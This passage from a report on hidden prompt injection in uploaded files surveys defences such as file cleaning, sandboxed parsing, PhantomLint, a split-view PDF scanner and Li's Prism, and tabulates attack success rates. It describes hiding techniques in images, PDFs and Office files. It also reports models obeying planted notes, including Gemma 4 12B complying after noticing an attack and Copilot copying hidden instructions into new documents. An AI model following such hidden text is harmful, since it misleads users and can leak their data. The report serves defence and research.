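| Web pages and emails | Thousands of injections on live websites | Browsing agents and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Real use, no confirmed victim |
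| Non-visible data in a photo file | One applicant's headshot | None known | One real attempt, no reported effect |
| Labels on Docker images | None known | Ask Gordon | Demonstration only |
| Text in a picture's pixels, including text that resizing reveals | None known | Gemini CLI, Cursor and others | Demonstrations only |
| Replaced text and misleading fonts in PDFs | None known | False answers from commercial services | Demonstrations only |
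| Alt text, hidden sheets and number formats in Office files | None known | False answers from chat assistants | Demonstrations only |
| Document properties, speaker notes and hidden slides | None known | None known | Neither, though some extractors read them |
| Polyglot files | Attacks on other software | None known | Neither for AI agents |
| Flaws in parsers | Attacks on ExifTool, with no AI product named | Published flaws in document loaders and model servers | Known flaws, no confirmed AI victim |

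## Cleaning files before a model reads them

A service that accepts files from strangers can remove much of their hidden content before a model reads them. Defence and intelligence organisations have long used similar technology to move data between systems with different security levels, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. Moving data this way takes more than a single appliance between two networks, according to *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

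Most official advice on cleaning files aims to stop malware and leaks of secret documents. An AI service needs that protection too, but it also has to keep the model from reading text that no person saw. The table lists, in order, the steps of a pipeline that does both.

| Step | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept few formats | Attacks on parsers the service doesn't need | Anything in an accepted format |
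| Identify the type and reject contradictions | Renamed and mislabelled files | Polyglots whose clues all agree |
| Open the file in isolation | Most of the damage from a parser flaw | Hidden or false text |
| Write a new image | Metadata, and archives or scripts stored with the picture | Words in the pixels |
| Drop metadata or label it | Strangers' captions that look like ordinary text | False values in the fields the service keeps |
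| Rebuild the document | Macros, scripts and embedded files | Hidden text and misleading number formats, unless the rules cover them |
| Compare the text with the page | Text that only the model would read | Visible instructions and visible false claims |
| Show the user what the model received | Mistakes that a person would notice | Anything the user doesn't check |

### Accepting and identifying files

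OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet*, a security non-profit's guidance for web developers, recommends that a service accept only the formats it needs. A recruitment site, for example, might accept résumés only as .docx or PDF files. Each excluded format gives attackers one less parser to target. The Apache Tika flaw that could add private files to the extracted text was in a parser for scientific data, which a recruitment site doesn't need. OWASP warns against relying on a list of banned extensions instead, because it would have to anticipate every dangerous format.

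OWASP also advises against accepting ZIP files, because they can contain any type of file. Office documents are ZIP archives too, so the service needs to make an exception for them after checking their contents to confirm their type.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, lists three ways to check a file's type: read its extension, read its header, and test whether it follows its format's specification. OWASP adds that the declared type is trivial to fake and that a signature check alone is easy to defeat. The service should reject a file if the checks disagree, and otherwise treat it as the agreed type at every later step. A detector such as PolyConv may still catch a polyglot that passes these checks, or the polyglot may lose its second format when the service rebuilds the file.

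The Australian rules also require organisations to decrypt encrypted files for checking and to block any file they can't inspect. A password-protected PDF could therefore be checked only with its password. Strict rules like these will block some files that were mislabelled by accident, such as a JPEG with a .png extension. For such cases, GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of a manual from New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, recommends that a trusted person other than the sender review a suspicious file before the organisation lets it through.

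OWASP recommends giving each upload a new, randomly generated name to protect the server. LlamaIndex and similar frameworks may add the file name to the text they send to the model, so renaming also keeps any text in the original name away from the model. If users need the original name, the service can display it without putting it in the prompt.

### Opening files in isolation

Even a format check involves parsing the file, so the parser should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. The sandbox needs no internet connection, passwords or access to other customers' files. Without them, an attacker who exploits a flaw like those in Tika or Unstructured would find little to steal or overwrite. The service can take the cleaned copy and extracted text out of the sandbox and delete the rest.

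The sandbox also needs resource limits, because a small archive can expand until it fills a disk. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests limiting processor time, memory and disk space during unpacking, and stopping the check if a file exceeds the limits. OWASP advises measuring a file's size after decompression. Both precautions apply to Office files too.

Virus scanning also belongs at this stage. Both intelligence agencies recommend using several scanning engines, because one may detect a malicious file that another misses. But virus scanners look for malware and are not designed to detect a false sentence in a hidden paragraph.

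### Rewriting images and labelling metadata

The service can clean the holiday photo by rebuilding it from its pixels, as ImSan does. The new file has no EXIF fields, no archive after the picture and no script, but it keeps any instructions drawn in the picture, which a vision model can still read. OWASP's statement that rewriting an image destroys any malicious content injected into it is therefore roughly true for the web servers OWASP has in mind, but not for vision models.

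The program has to rotate the pixels according to the EXIF orientation value before it discards the EXIF fields. It should also fill transparent areas with the background colour that the user sees. If the model needs a smaller picture, the program should shrink it at this stage, so that later checks and the user's preview use the picture the model will get.

GCSB's list of metadata to remove includes EXIF data in JPEGs and document properties in Office files. Its metadata check is mainly meant to stop information from leaving an organisation, but removing the same fields from incoming files also stops the model from reading a caption written by a stranger. Many tasks, such as reading a receipt, don't need these fields.

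Some tasks depend on metadata. For example, an insurer may want to know when and where a claimant took a photo. The service can extract those two fields and pass them to the model separately from the picture, labeled as unverified data from the file.

GCSB wrote its advice on validating data for other purposes, but it is useful here. It recommends checking that numeric fields contain only numbers, that values fall within an expected range, and that text keeps to a set length and character set. A photo's date field should therefore contain only a date, and its GPS position should be two numbers within the possible range. This leaves no room for an instruction in either field, although a correctly formatted date may still be false. A caption is harder to validate because almost any sentence could be one, so the service should leave captions out unless the task needs them. The label may make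 a model more cautious about a caption, but can't guarantee it.

### Rebuilding documents

Content disarm and reconstruction can do for documents what ImSan does for images. For the Word report, the list of permitted parts might include paragraphs, tables, pictures, headers, footers and footnotes. Macros, embedded files and document properties would disappear because they are not on the list, even if no one had recognised them as dangerous.

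The two agencies describe two ways to clean a file. Sanitisation keeps the file's format and removes risky content, such as macros from a Word file or JavaScript from a PDF. Conversion turns the file into another format. GCSB considers conversion more secure and recommends sanitisation where conversion isn't suitable.

That ranking makes sense for malicious code but is a poor guide for AI. Both agencies give the same four examples of conversion, and the results for a model would be very different:

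- **PowerPoint to images** normally removes speaker notes and alt text, and it preserves the layout of each slide.
- **Word to PDF** usually drops hidden text and keeps the footer, because the converter draws the document as it would print. An extractor may still misread the resulting PDF.
- **Excel to CSV**, a plain-text table, discards the number formats. Depending on the converter, the new file may contain the stored million or the displayed thousand from Li's budget.
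- **PDF to plain text** removes scripts but can turn white, transparent and off-page text into ordinary text. It also destroys the evidence that the text was hidden.

An AI service that followed the last example would protect its computers and expose its model.

Reconstructing a file in its original format has a similar weakness. Li argues that the five documents that misled AI products would pass through such a tool because they were valid Office files without malware. A tool that faithfully copies all permitted parts would also copy the hidden security certificate and the budget's number format. Li doesn't report testing any commercial reconstruction tools, and some may have stricter rules.

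Checking that a file is valid doesn't solve this either. OWASP suggests validating Microsoft Office documents with the Apache POI library. But Tika, which uses POI to read these files, passed on a lot of hidden text in Li's tests. To protect a model, the program that rebuilds a document has to work out what a person would see and keep only that.

### PhantomLint

A service can also look for hidden text by comparing the extracted text with the page. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages. The tool first divides the document into blocks of text and searches each one for phrases that resemble a list of ten typical instructions to an AI reviewer or recruiter. When it finds one, it renders the smallest part of the page that contains the block and reads the picture with OCR. It then compares the results:

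reported text = suspicious phrases ∩ (extracted text − text found by OCR)

The tool therefore reports a phrase only if it looks like an instruction and is missing from the visible page. This lets a paper about prompt injection quote an instruction openly without triggering an alarm. A filter that reads only the extracted text can't reliably distinguish a quoted instruction from a hidden one. The check also works however the text was hidden, so the tool doesn't need separate rules for white letters, tiny letters or text off the page.

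Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. It found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents that Murray made for the test, which covered nine ways of hiding text. It also found the instructions in all 113 real documents that contained hidden ones, mostly résumés and research preprints, and flagged none of six documents with visible instructions. The result on the 113 documents probably overstates how well the tool detects hidden instructions, because Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for phrases similar to those on the tool's list.

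The remaining 3,257 documents were papers that ICML accepted in 2025. PhantomLint flagged three (about 0.09%), all false alarms caused by OCR errors. Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. Authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them. The false-alarm rate is low either way, but this test doesn't show how many attacks the tool would miss.

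PhantomLint's main limitation is that it looks only for instructions, so it would probably miss the hidden security certificate in Li's report, which contained only a false fact. Comparing every block with the page would cover false facts too, but it would take longer and OCR errors would cause many more false alarms. The tool is already slow, averaging 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 19 hours for 1,000 papers.

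### The split-view scanner

Liu and Ming call a PDF "split-view" if the text a person sees differs from the text an extractor gets. Their scanner searches a PDF's internal structure for features that make this possible, such as replacement text, switched-off layers and fonts without a reliable translation table. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper because it doesn't render the pages. Rendering them and running OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same computer.

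Each of the scanner's rules flagged the test file for the gap it was designed to find. The rules therefore work as intended, but a new kind of gap might not trigger any of them. Liu and Ming also ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, which they treated as harmless. The table shows the share of files with at least one finding of each kind.

| Finding | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
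|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Unclear reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font that an extractor may misread | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The scanner finds replaced or hidden text rarely enough that a person can examine each case. Font problems are too common in academic papers to justify rejecting a file. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of those findings by hand, and all were harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a full comparison of text and page, not to block files by itself.

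The scanner also flagged five of seven samples from another public collection of PDF attacks. One of the two it missed had its text in the metadata, which the scanner doesn't check, so a service that uses it still has to decide what to do with a PDF's title, author and other properties.

### Showing the user what the model received

A preview of the extracted text would give the owner of Li's budget a chance to notice that the model had received the wrong total. For a long document, the service could highlight only the passages where the extracted text and the page differ.

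Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects a file and another acts on the model's output. For example, a manager may approve the budget in Excel before a colleague asks an agent to prepare the payment. The manager would already have approved the budget by the time a preview appeared in the colleague's chat. The service could store the extracted text with the file, so that the manager approves the version the agent will use.

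### Filtering text or rendering every page

Developers can supply a document's text to a model in three main ways. They can filter the text extractor's output, render every page as an image, or reconstruct from the file itself what a person would see.

Filtering is the easiest option to add because the existing extractor stays in place, but it has performed poorly, as PromptGuard's low detection rate showed. Thienpreecha and Subramanian recommend screening the document's structure before extraction discards it, and keeping further safeguards around the model.

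A filter inside the extractor can still use the size and position of the text. OpenDataLoader was the only extractor in Liu and Ming's study that advertised built-in protection against prompt injection in PDFs. It stopped three of the eleven kinds of hidden text. It was also vulnerable to one kind of replaced text and two kinds of changed reading order. The Kimi service removed most of the separate hidden paragraphs in the tests, but other hidden text still reached the model. Neither filter checked whether the remaining text matched what the page showed.

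Rendering removes the extractor's text. Liu and Ming consider it the strongest defence against split-view PDFs if the service renders every page. Gemini's web chat lost this protection on a 120-page file. A service that renders short documents and extracts long ones should at least tell users when it switches.

The program that renders the page can also make mistakes. Li rendered documents with LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, the Mac file previewer, and one of them misread the number format in the budget. A model relying on that program's image would have received a wrong total even though the service had rendered everything. The vision model that reads the image may also misread small print or follow an instruction visible on the page.

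### How Prism reconstructs the human view

Prism, Li's defence for Office documents, takes the third approach. It computes most of the human view from the file and renders only what the file leaves open. Its first component, the static interpreter, applies five operations to a file *f* to produce the cleaned text *C(f)*:

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

The operations run in order from innermost to outermost. *Atoms* collects every piece of content, such as a run of text or a spreadsheet cell. *Visible* removes the pieces that Office hides by default. *Display* applies number formats, so the stored 1,000,000 becomes 1,000. *Order* arranges the pieces in the sequence the standard defines, and *serialize* joins them into text.

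These rules depend on context. The interpreter removes white text only if the page is white. It keeps the footer with the pump's pressure limit because the main document refers to it, but would discard a footer that the document never uses. Some Office files also store two versions of the same passage for compatibility with older programs, and the interpreter keeps only one. It doesn't use a language model, so an instruction in the document can't change its rules.

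The standard doesn't fix where everything appears on the page. In Li's example, a floating text box negates a sentence. One program may show the box inside the sentence while another shows it elsewhere, so you can't tell from the file alone what the reader saw. For such cases, Prism's second component, the render oracle, draws the document with two programs, has a vision model read each picture, and compares the results. Prism uses their order if they agree and otherwise marks the passage as ambiguous.

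### Tests of Prism

Prism recovered the human view for all five of Li's original documents. Li then made 28 more, with seven variations on each of the four problems the interpreter handles: hidden text, missing visible text, number formats and hidden letters. The interpreter's output matched the human view for all 28, and MarkItDown's matched it for none. When Li gave both versions to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, the models gave the false answer in all 84 trials with MarkItDown's text and in none of the 84 with Prism's.

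The 28 documents are better evidence than the original five, but Li designed both the documents and the defence. A broader check used the marker documents from Li's study of extractors. The interpreter let through no markers from the 17 places that are not visible to a reader in the Word and Excel files, and it recovered the markers from all ten visible places in the Word files.

Li tested the render oracle on 26 PowerPoint slides. It recovered the reading order of all 14 slides that had one clear order, including eight that Li designed to mislead an extractor. The other 12 had features, such as overlapping or rotated boxes, that programs may draw differently. The two programs disagreed on one slide, where two boxes overlapped completely, and the oracle flagged it.

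Prism's interpreter doesn't yet cover chart text or printed headers in Excel, or the places where PowerPoint files keep text, and it only approximates where some text boxes sit in Word. Li leaves open how well Prism handles text that Office displays but a person can't make out. The two rendering programs could make the same mistake, and the vision model's readings may change when its developer updates it. Visible text might also influence how the vision model orders a page.

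### The cost for 1,000 files

The interpreter takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document on average, compared with 63 milliseconds for MarkItDown. The render oracle takes about 12 seconds, roughly 24,000 times as long as the interpreter, so Prism's total processing time depends almost entirely on how many files need rendering.

In Li's sample of real files, about 21% of Word documents contained a text box or text in a drawing. At that rate, 210 out of 1,000 Word documents would need the oracle. At 12 seconds each, those 210 would take 42 minutes, while the interpreter would process all 1,000 in about a tenth of a second.

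| 1,000 files of this type | Share that needs rendering | Rendering time |
|---|---|---|
| Excel workbooks | 4% | 8 minutes |
| Word documents | 21% | 42 minutes |
| PowerPoint presentations | 99% | 3.3 hours |

Rendering all 1,000 Word documents at the same speed would take 3.3 hours, so Prism avoids nearly four fifths of that work. It avoids almost none of the work for presentations, because nearly every slide deck has several text boxes whose order the file doesn't define.

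These times assume that one machine processes the files in sequence. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total machine time, and long documents will take longer than average. Twelve seconds is tolerable for someone who uploads a single presentation to a chat, but a company that indexes a million presentations would need about 138 days of machine time and would be strongly tempted to skip the rendering.

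### Coding agents and Prism's checking mode

Prism protects a model only if all the model's information about a document comes through Prism. Li's assumption that it does is realistic for a chat upload or a search index, where the company's own software supplies the text, an arrangement Li calls mediation mode.

A coding agent can easily bypass file cleaning. If the original Word report is in its working folder, the agent may unzip it, convert it with pandoc or write a program to read it, even if a cleaned copy exists elsewhere. Any pipeline built for uploads has the same problem, including one that rewrites images, because an agent with a command line can still print the original photo's EXIF fields.

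If the task is only to read the document, a company can give the agent just the cleaned copy. This works less well if the agent has to edit the document, since the copy may lack formulas, comments and other parts the owner wants to keep. Access to the original can also help the agent, as it helped Claude Code and Antigravity in Li's tests.

For these agents, Li recommends Prism's checking mode, which leaves the agent's access unchanged. The checker compares an extractor's output with Prism's reconstruction and reports hidden content, missing visible content, number-format mismatches and changes in order. When Claude Code gave the budget's stored total, a report that the cell displays 1,000 could have prompted the agent or its user to check the figure.

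Li ran the checking mode on 193 harmless files from a collection used to test Apache POI. It flagged five (2.6%): three presentations and two Word documents. Li counted all five as false alarms, although several contained real differences, such as text placed off a slide. With so few files, the true rate for similar documents could plausibly be from 1% to 6%, and a company's files may differ from those in a test collection. The result also gives little information about speaker notes, which most presentations contain, because the interpreter doesn't yet cover text in PowerPoint files.

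The checker ignores some changes in the order of whole lines because ordinary slides often store their text out of order, so it can miss some slides that an attacker has rearranged. Mediation mode would send those slides to the render oracle. The checker also reports differences that depend on the rendering program, but it doesn't decide which version is right.

Li measured how often the checker raises false alarms but does not report testing whether a coding agent acts on its warnings. An agent might read the warning and still use the wrong total. For payments and other consequential tasks, the software that runs the agent could pause and show the warning to a person. The checker also needs the extractor's output for comparison. An agent that reads one cell with its own short program may never produce a full text to check, so the company would have to run the checker on the file before the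 agent starts work.

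## What cleaning costs and what it cannot stop

Prism gives a model roughly what a sighted person sees when a document is open in its default view. This keeps out most text from strangers, but it also removes text that some people need, and it does not stop instructions or false statements that are visible on the page.

### Alt text and speaker notes

Li classes alt text and speaker notes as invisible because Office's default views omit them, but notes that other parts of Office may show them. For blind people, though, alt text is part of the document, because a screen reader reads it aloud in place of the picture. If a blind user asks an assistant about a photo in a Word report and the service has deleted the alt text, the assistant can't discuss the description the user has just heard.

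The same problem arises when the model can't see the picture. If a service passes on only a Word file's text, alt text is the only description of the beach the model could receive. Deleting alt text would have blocked the false vendor approval in Li's compliance report, but it also removes every accurate description. A service could send the picture to a vision model instead, but that costs more.

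Speaker notes are harder to handle with a fixed rule, because the right choice depends on who is asking. Slides often show only a few words, with the argument in the notes. A presenter who uploads a deck and asks for a summary probably wants the notes included, but a manager who has seen only the slide show may not. Most presentations have notes, so a service that always drops them or always includes them will often be wrong.

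### Dates, places and hidden text as evidence

Metadata can help a model detect a forgery as well as deceive it. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a photo whose GPS position contradicts the scene, a conflict that only the model is in a position to catch. If the service deletes the coordinates, they can't deceive the model, but the model can't use them to detect the forgery either.

Deleting hidden text can also destroy evidence. Brazilian courts fined lawyers for white text in their filings. If the courts' software had silently deleted that text, the courts would not have known about it.

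Forensic examiners avoid this loss by preserving the original and letting the model work on a copy. They also record a hash of the original, a short code computed from its bytes, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. An ordinary service can do the same and keep a list of what it removed from the copy. But the service then also keeps home addresses, GPS positions and other private data that it might prefer to delete.

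### Provenance records and the EU's marking duty

C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets cameras and software attach a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Anyone can check the signature to see whether the record has changed. An image cleaner such as ImSan discards the record with the other metadata, so a newspaper that receives the cleaned copy can't use the record to check where the picture came from.

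European law will soon make such records much more common. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that the EU was still drafting common technical standards when the second deadline arrived.

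This duty falls on the company whose system generates the content. It doesn't prohibit a recruitment site or an insurer from stripping the metadata from a file it receives. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that even the provider doesn't have to keep a full record of a file's history. The Commission also treats metadata as a less robust mark, sufficient on its own only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the car.

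The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that it received a positive adequacy assessment. Providers that sign it must generally mark images, video, audio and documents with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. IPTC (2026), the body responsible for the IPTC photo fields, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that currently fits the Code's description of signed metadata.

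Rewriting a picture deletes its metadata, but the watermark should survive. The Code requires marks to withstand ordinary processing such as screenshots, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. IPTC expects fact-checkers to be able to build tools that recognise AI images even after someone strips the metadata. Whether a watermark survives heavy shrinking depends on the method.

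The Code requires providers that sign it to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, on any input that their system transforms into an output. If a user uploads an AI-generated beach photo and asks for a different sky, the edited photo should keep the mark. The European Commission allows exceptions for legitimate processing, such as security audits, but doesn't mention routine cleaning of uploads. Stripping a temporary copy that a model only reads is probably acceptable, because the original keeps its mark and no unmarked picture leaves the service.

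Publishing the stripped copy is riskier. Signatories to the Code must prohibit their customers from intentionally removing the marks, with the same exceptions. A business that cleans AI-generated pictures and posts them online could therefore break its contract with the provider even if the Act's marking duty doesn't apply to it. The Code only "encourages" signatories that run online platforms or search engines to preserve the marks there.

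The Commission's guidelines also exempt very short outputs, including image captions and alt text, from marking. A service therefore can't assume that unmarked alt text came from a person.

A service can meet both security and provenance needs by checking the signature on a file's provenance record before cleaning the file. It can then store the result and give the model a fixed value, such as "marked as AI-generated", instead of the record's free text. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may still contain false statements or text that is unsafe for a model to read.

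### Keeping the text and labelling its source

A service can keep alt text without mixing it into the main text by passing it on in a separate block, labeled as a picture description that isn't visible on the page.

| Content | Who may need it | How a service can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | Blind users, and models that receive only text | Label it as an unseen picture description |
| Speaker notes | Presenters and their colleagues | Include them on request, separately from the slides |
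| Date and GPS position | Insurers and investigators | Pass on checked values, labelled as unverified |
| C2PA record | Publishers and fact-checkers | Check it before cleaning and keep the original |

The best evidence for labels comes from a 2024 study of "spotlighting" by Hines and colleagues, cited by Breitinger and colleagues. Spotlighting marks untrusted content so that a model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions, and it reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Hines and colleagues also warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

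That warning matters for commercial products because they tend to send the same hidden prompts for every customer, so an attacker can study a copy in advance. The software should therefore use a marker that changes with each request. Breitinger and colleagues also consider having the software mark every tool result a stronger defense than telling the model once, in its general instructions, that case files are evidence. The single instruction is easy to add, but its effect varies.

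Models don't always follow such boundaries. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about prompt injection, describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on how models identify who wrote a piece of text. The models relied more on the text's style than on the tags around it. When the researchers rewrote hostile text to look less like a model's own reasoning, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a person would have seen the same meaning in both versions. Willison's example is a request for forbidden information, so the effect on a note hidden in a file could differ.

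A label on a false fact is meant instead to make the model treat the fact as doubtful, or at least mention its source. In Li's controlled test, no model flagged any of the extracted text as doubtful, not even a total a thousand times too large. Nothing in that text showed which parts were hidden or reformatted, and Li did not test a labelled version. In Howard's quiz, Claude told the user about the hidden problem but still solved it, which hints at what labels might do.

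If labels usually have that effect, they would help someone reading the answer, but they wouldn't stop an agent from acting on the hidden text. They therefore suit text that a user needs, such as alt text.

### Instructions and false claims in plain sight

The three attacks by Breitinger and colleagues used ordinary text files with nothing concealed. A cleaner that kept exactly what a human reader sees would have passed every word to the model. The examiner could have read the notes in the files, but in the experiments read only the model's answer.

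Such text would be hard to filter because the same sentence can be read as a statement or a command. An examiner who reads "this file has been verified irrelevant" will treat it as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, and no one can tell from the sentence alone whether a model will treat it as a command.

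False claims are harder still to stop. One detector, DataSentinel, gives a model a test instruction along with the untrusted text and raises an alarm if the model abandons the test. A false claim doesn't divert the model from the test, so DataSentinel raises no alarm. If the Word report openly but falsely states that the supplier holds a security certificate, Prism will correctly preserve the sentence. Only another source, such as the certifier's register, can show that it is false.

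In the rhinoceros experiment, the researchers later supplied such a source by giving the model a tool for viewing the photos. Gemma 4 12B then reported that the planted note contradicted the pictures. The tool stopped the attack on one of the two models they tried.

### How often current models obey injected instructions

AI companies train their models to ignore instructions in the content they read. Willison reports that in July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic, pointing to the system card for Claude Opus 5, called the model "our least prompt injectable model yet". Results since then range from complete resistance to frequent failure, depending mainly on how hard the attacker tries and what protects the model.

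| Test in 2026 | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode | 0 of 720 attempts |
| Public email challenge | Claude Opus 4.6 in the agent OpenClaw | 0 of about 6,000 attempts |
| Rehberger's archive attack | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode | About 80% of attempts |
| Chen and colleagues, up to 64 rewrites per task | Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% of tasks |
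| Chen and colleagues, up to 64 rewrites per task | GPT-5.5 | 65% of tasks |

Trajectory Labs used 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely. But repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, so the real uncertainty is larger. The test also covered the model together with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each of the agent's actions before it runs. The result therefore doesn't show that the model itself ignored every malicious instruction.

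The email challenge invited strangers to extract a secret from an AI assistant. About 2,000 people tried, and none succeeded. The assistant's prompt contained specific rules against revealing secrets or running commands on the basis of an email, and many products may lack such rules. Willison was impressed but still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker could succeed even after 6,000 failed attempts.

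Chen and colleagues' web tests simulated a more persistent attacker. Both their study and the one by Trajectory Labs tested Claude Sonnet 5, with very different results. The tasks also differed, since Chen and colleagues used web pages and Trajectory Labs used a coding agent with an extra classifier. Even so, a company that expects determined attackers should give more weight to the test in which the attacker could adapt.

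In an attack Johann Rehberger published in August, Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code without noticing that it would load a malicious file from that archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't address this kind of attack, because the attack doesn't rely on the model obeying an instruction.

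Smaller models that people run on their own computers may be much more vulnerable. Breitinger and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded less often against larger models, although they didn't measure exact rates. In the attack that contacted an outside server, Gemma 4 12B's reasoning mentioned that the note might be an attack, but the model still complied. A warning in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't protect against an attack unless other software acts on it.

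### Limiting what an agent can do

Permissions limit the damage when a model obeys a malicious instruction. In the forensic tests, the model could write files or reach the network only through tools that the examiner had added separately. Breitinger and colleagues suggest confining any such tool to a single case folder, preventing it from overwriting files, and blocking network traffic that the work doesn't require. They also recommend first trying a harmless test instruction to see whether a given combination of model, prompt and tools can be steered.

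Willison says an agent is in danger of leaking data when it can read private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, and the last is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests.

Fixed limits like these don't depend on a model's judgement, but they can have gaps. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't make Claude build an address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and in July the researcher Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

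Permissions can't protect the answer itself, so Breitinger and colleagues advise investigators to treat a model's output as a hypothesis to verify.

### Asking a person to approve each action

Many products ask the user for permission before an agent does something risky. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers worked through sessions in which one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused the command. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, and has made that mode the default for new sessions on most plans.

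Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He prefers to run agents in a sandbox with restricted file and network access, because an AI classifier can give different answers to similar cases. Breitinger and colleagues have similar doubts about human approval. Their software asked for approval before every tool call by default, but users could approve all future calls with a single click.

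The study tested a dangerous request in the middle of routine work, so it doesn't show that people would approve a rare and specific one as readily. Users have more reason to read an approval request if it appears only before the product sends money or shares a file, and if it shows the recipient and the amount. But a person who sees only the model's summary may approve a payment based on the same false total the model used.

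### Who is responsible for hidden text

AI companies acknowledge that files can mislead their models, but they differ in how much of the remaining risk they leave to users. OpenAI says that even in Lockdown Mode, an injection in an uploaded file "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode is "not meant for everyone" and recommended it to people at higher risk. Willison infers from this that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data.

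Anthropic has been more confident about coding agents. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said of the main risks that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". But Anthropic's response to PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork left some precautions to users.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but Håkon Måløy later reported that Copilot in Word could follow hidden instructions in a source document and copy them into the document it was writing. That document could then affect the next person who used it with Copilot. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, and at the end of July there was still no fix for the whole class of attack. Cleaning only the files that come from outside would miss documents that an organisation's own assistant had contaminated.

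One can reasonably argue that a model is behaving normally when it reads hidden text. Alt text and notes exist to be read, and Li agrees that hidden text doesn't reach the model through a parsing bug. The customer also decides which files to upload and which permissions to grant, so a company can't prevent every bad outcome.

Li nevertheless calls the difference between the page and the text extracted from it an attack surface, because an outsider can use it to change an answer. vLLM's developers went further and treated a similar mismatch in images as a security flaw. Rehberger warns that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and so become less careful.

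The designers of file formats have some responsibility too, since all of Li's misleading files followed the Office standard. But the standard specifies which text is hidden and how a number should appear, so an extractor could apply those rules, as Prism does. The standard doesn't specify the reading order of a slide. A future version could, but that wouldn't change existing presentations.

Users can't check text that a product extracts from a file and never shows them, though it is fair to expect them to look for false claims or suspicious instructions on a page they can read. The company that runs the product can record that text, disclose which parts of a file the product reads and show users where the extracted text differs from the visible page, so it should bear the main responsibility for hidden text.
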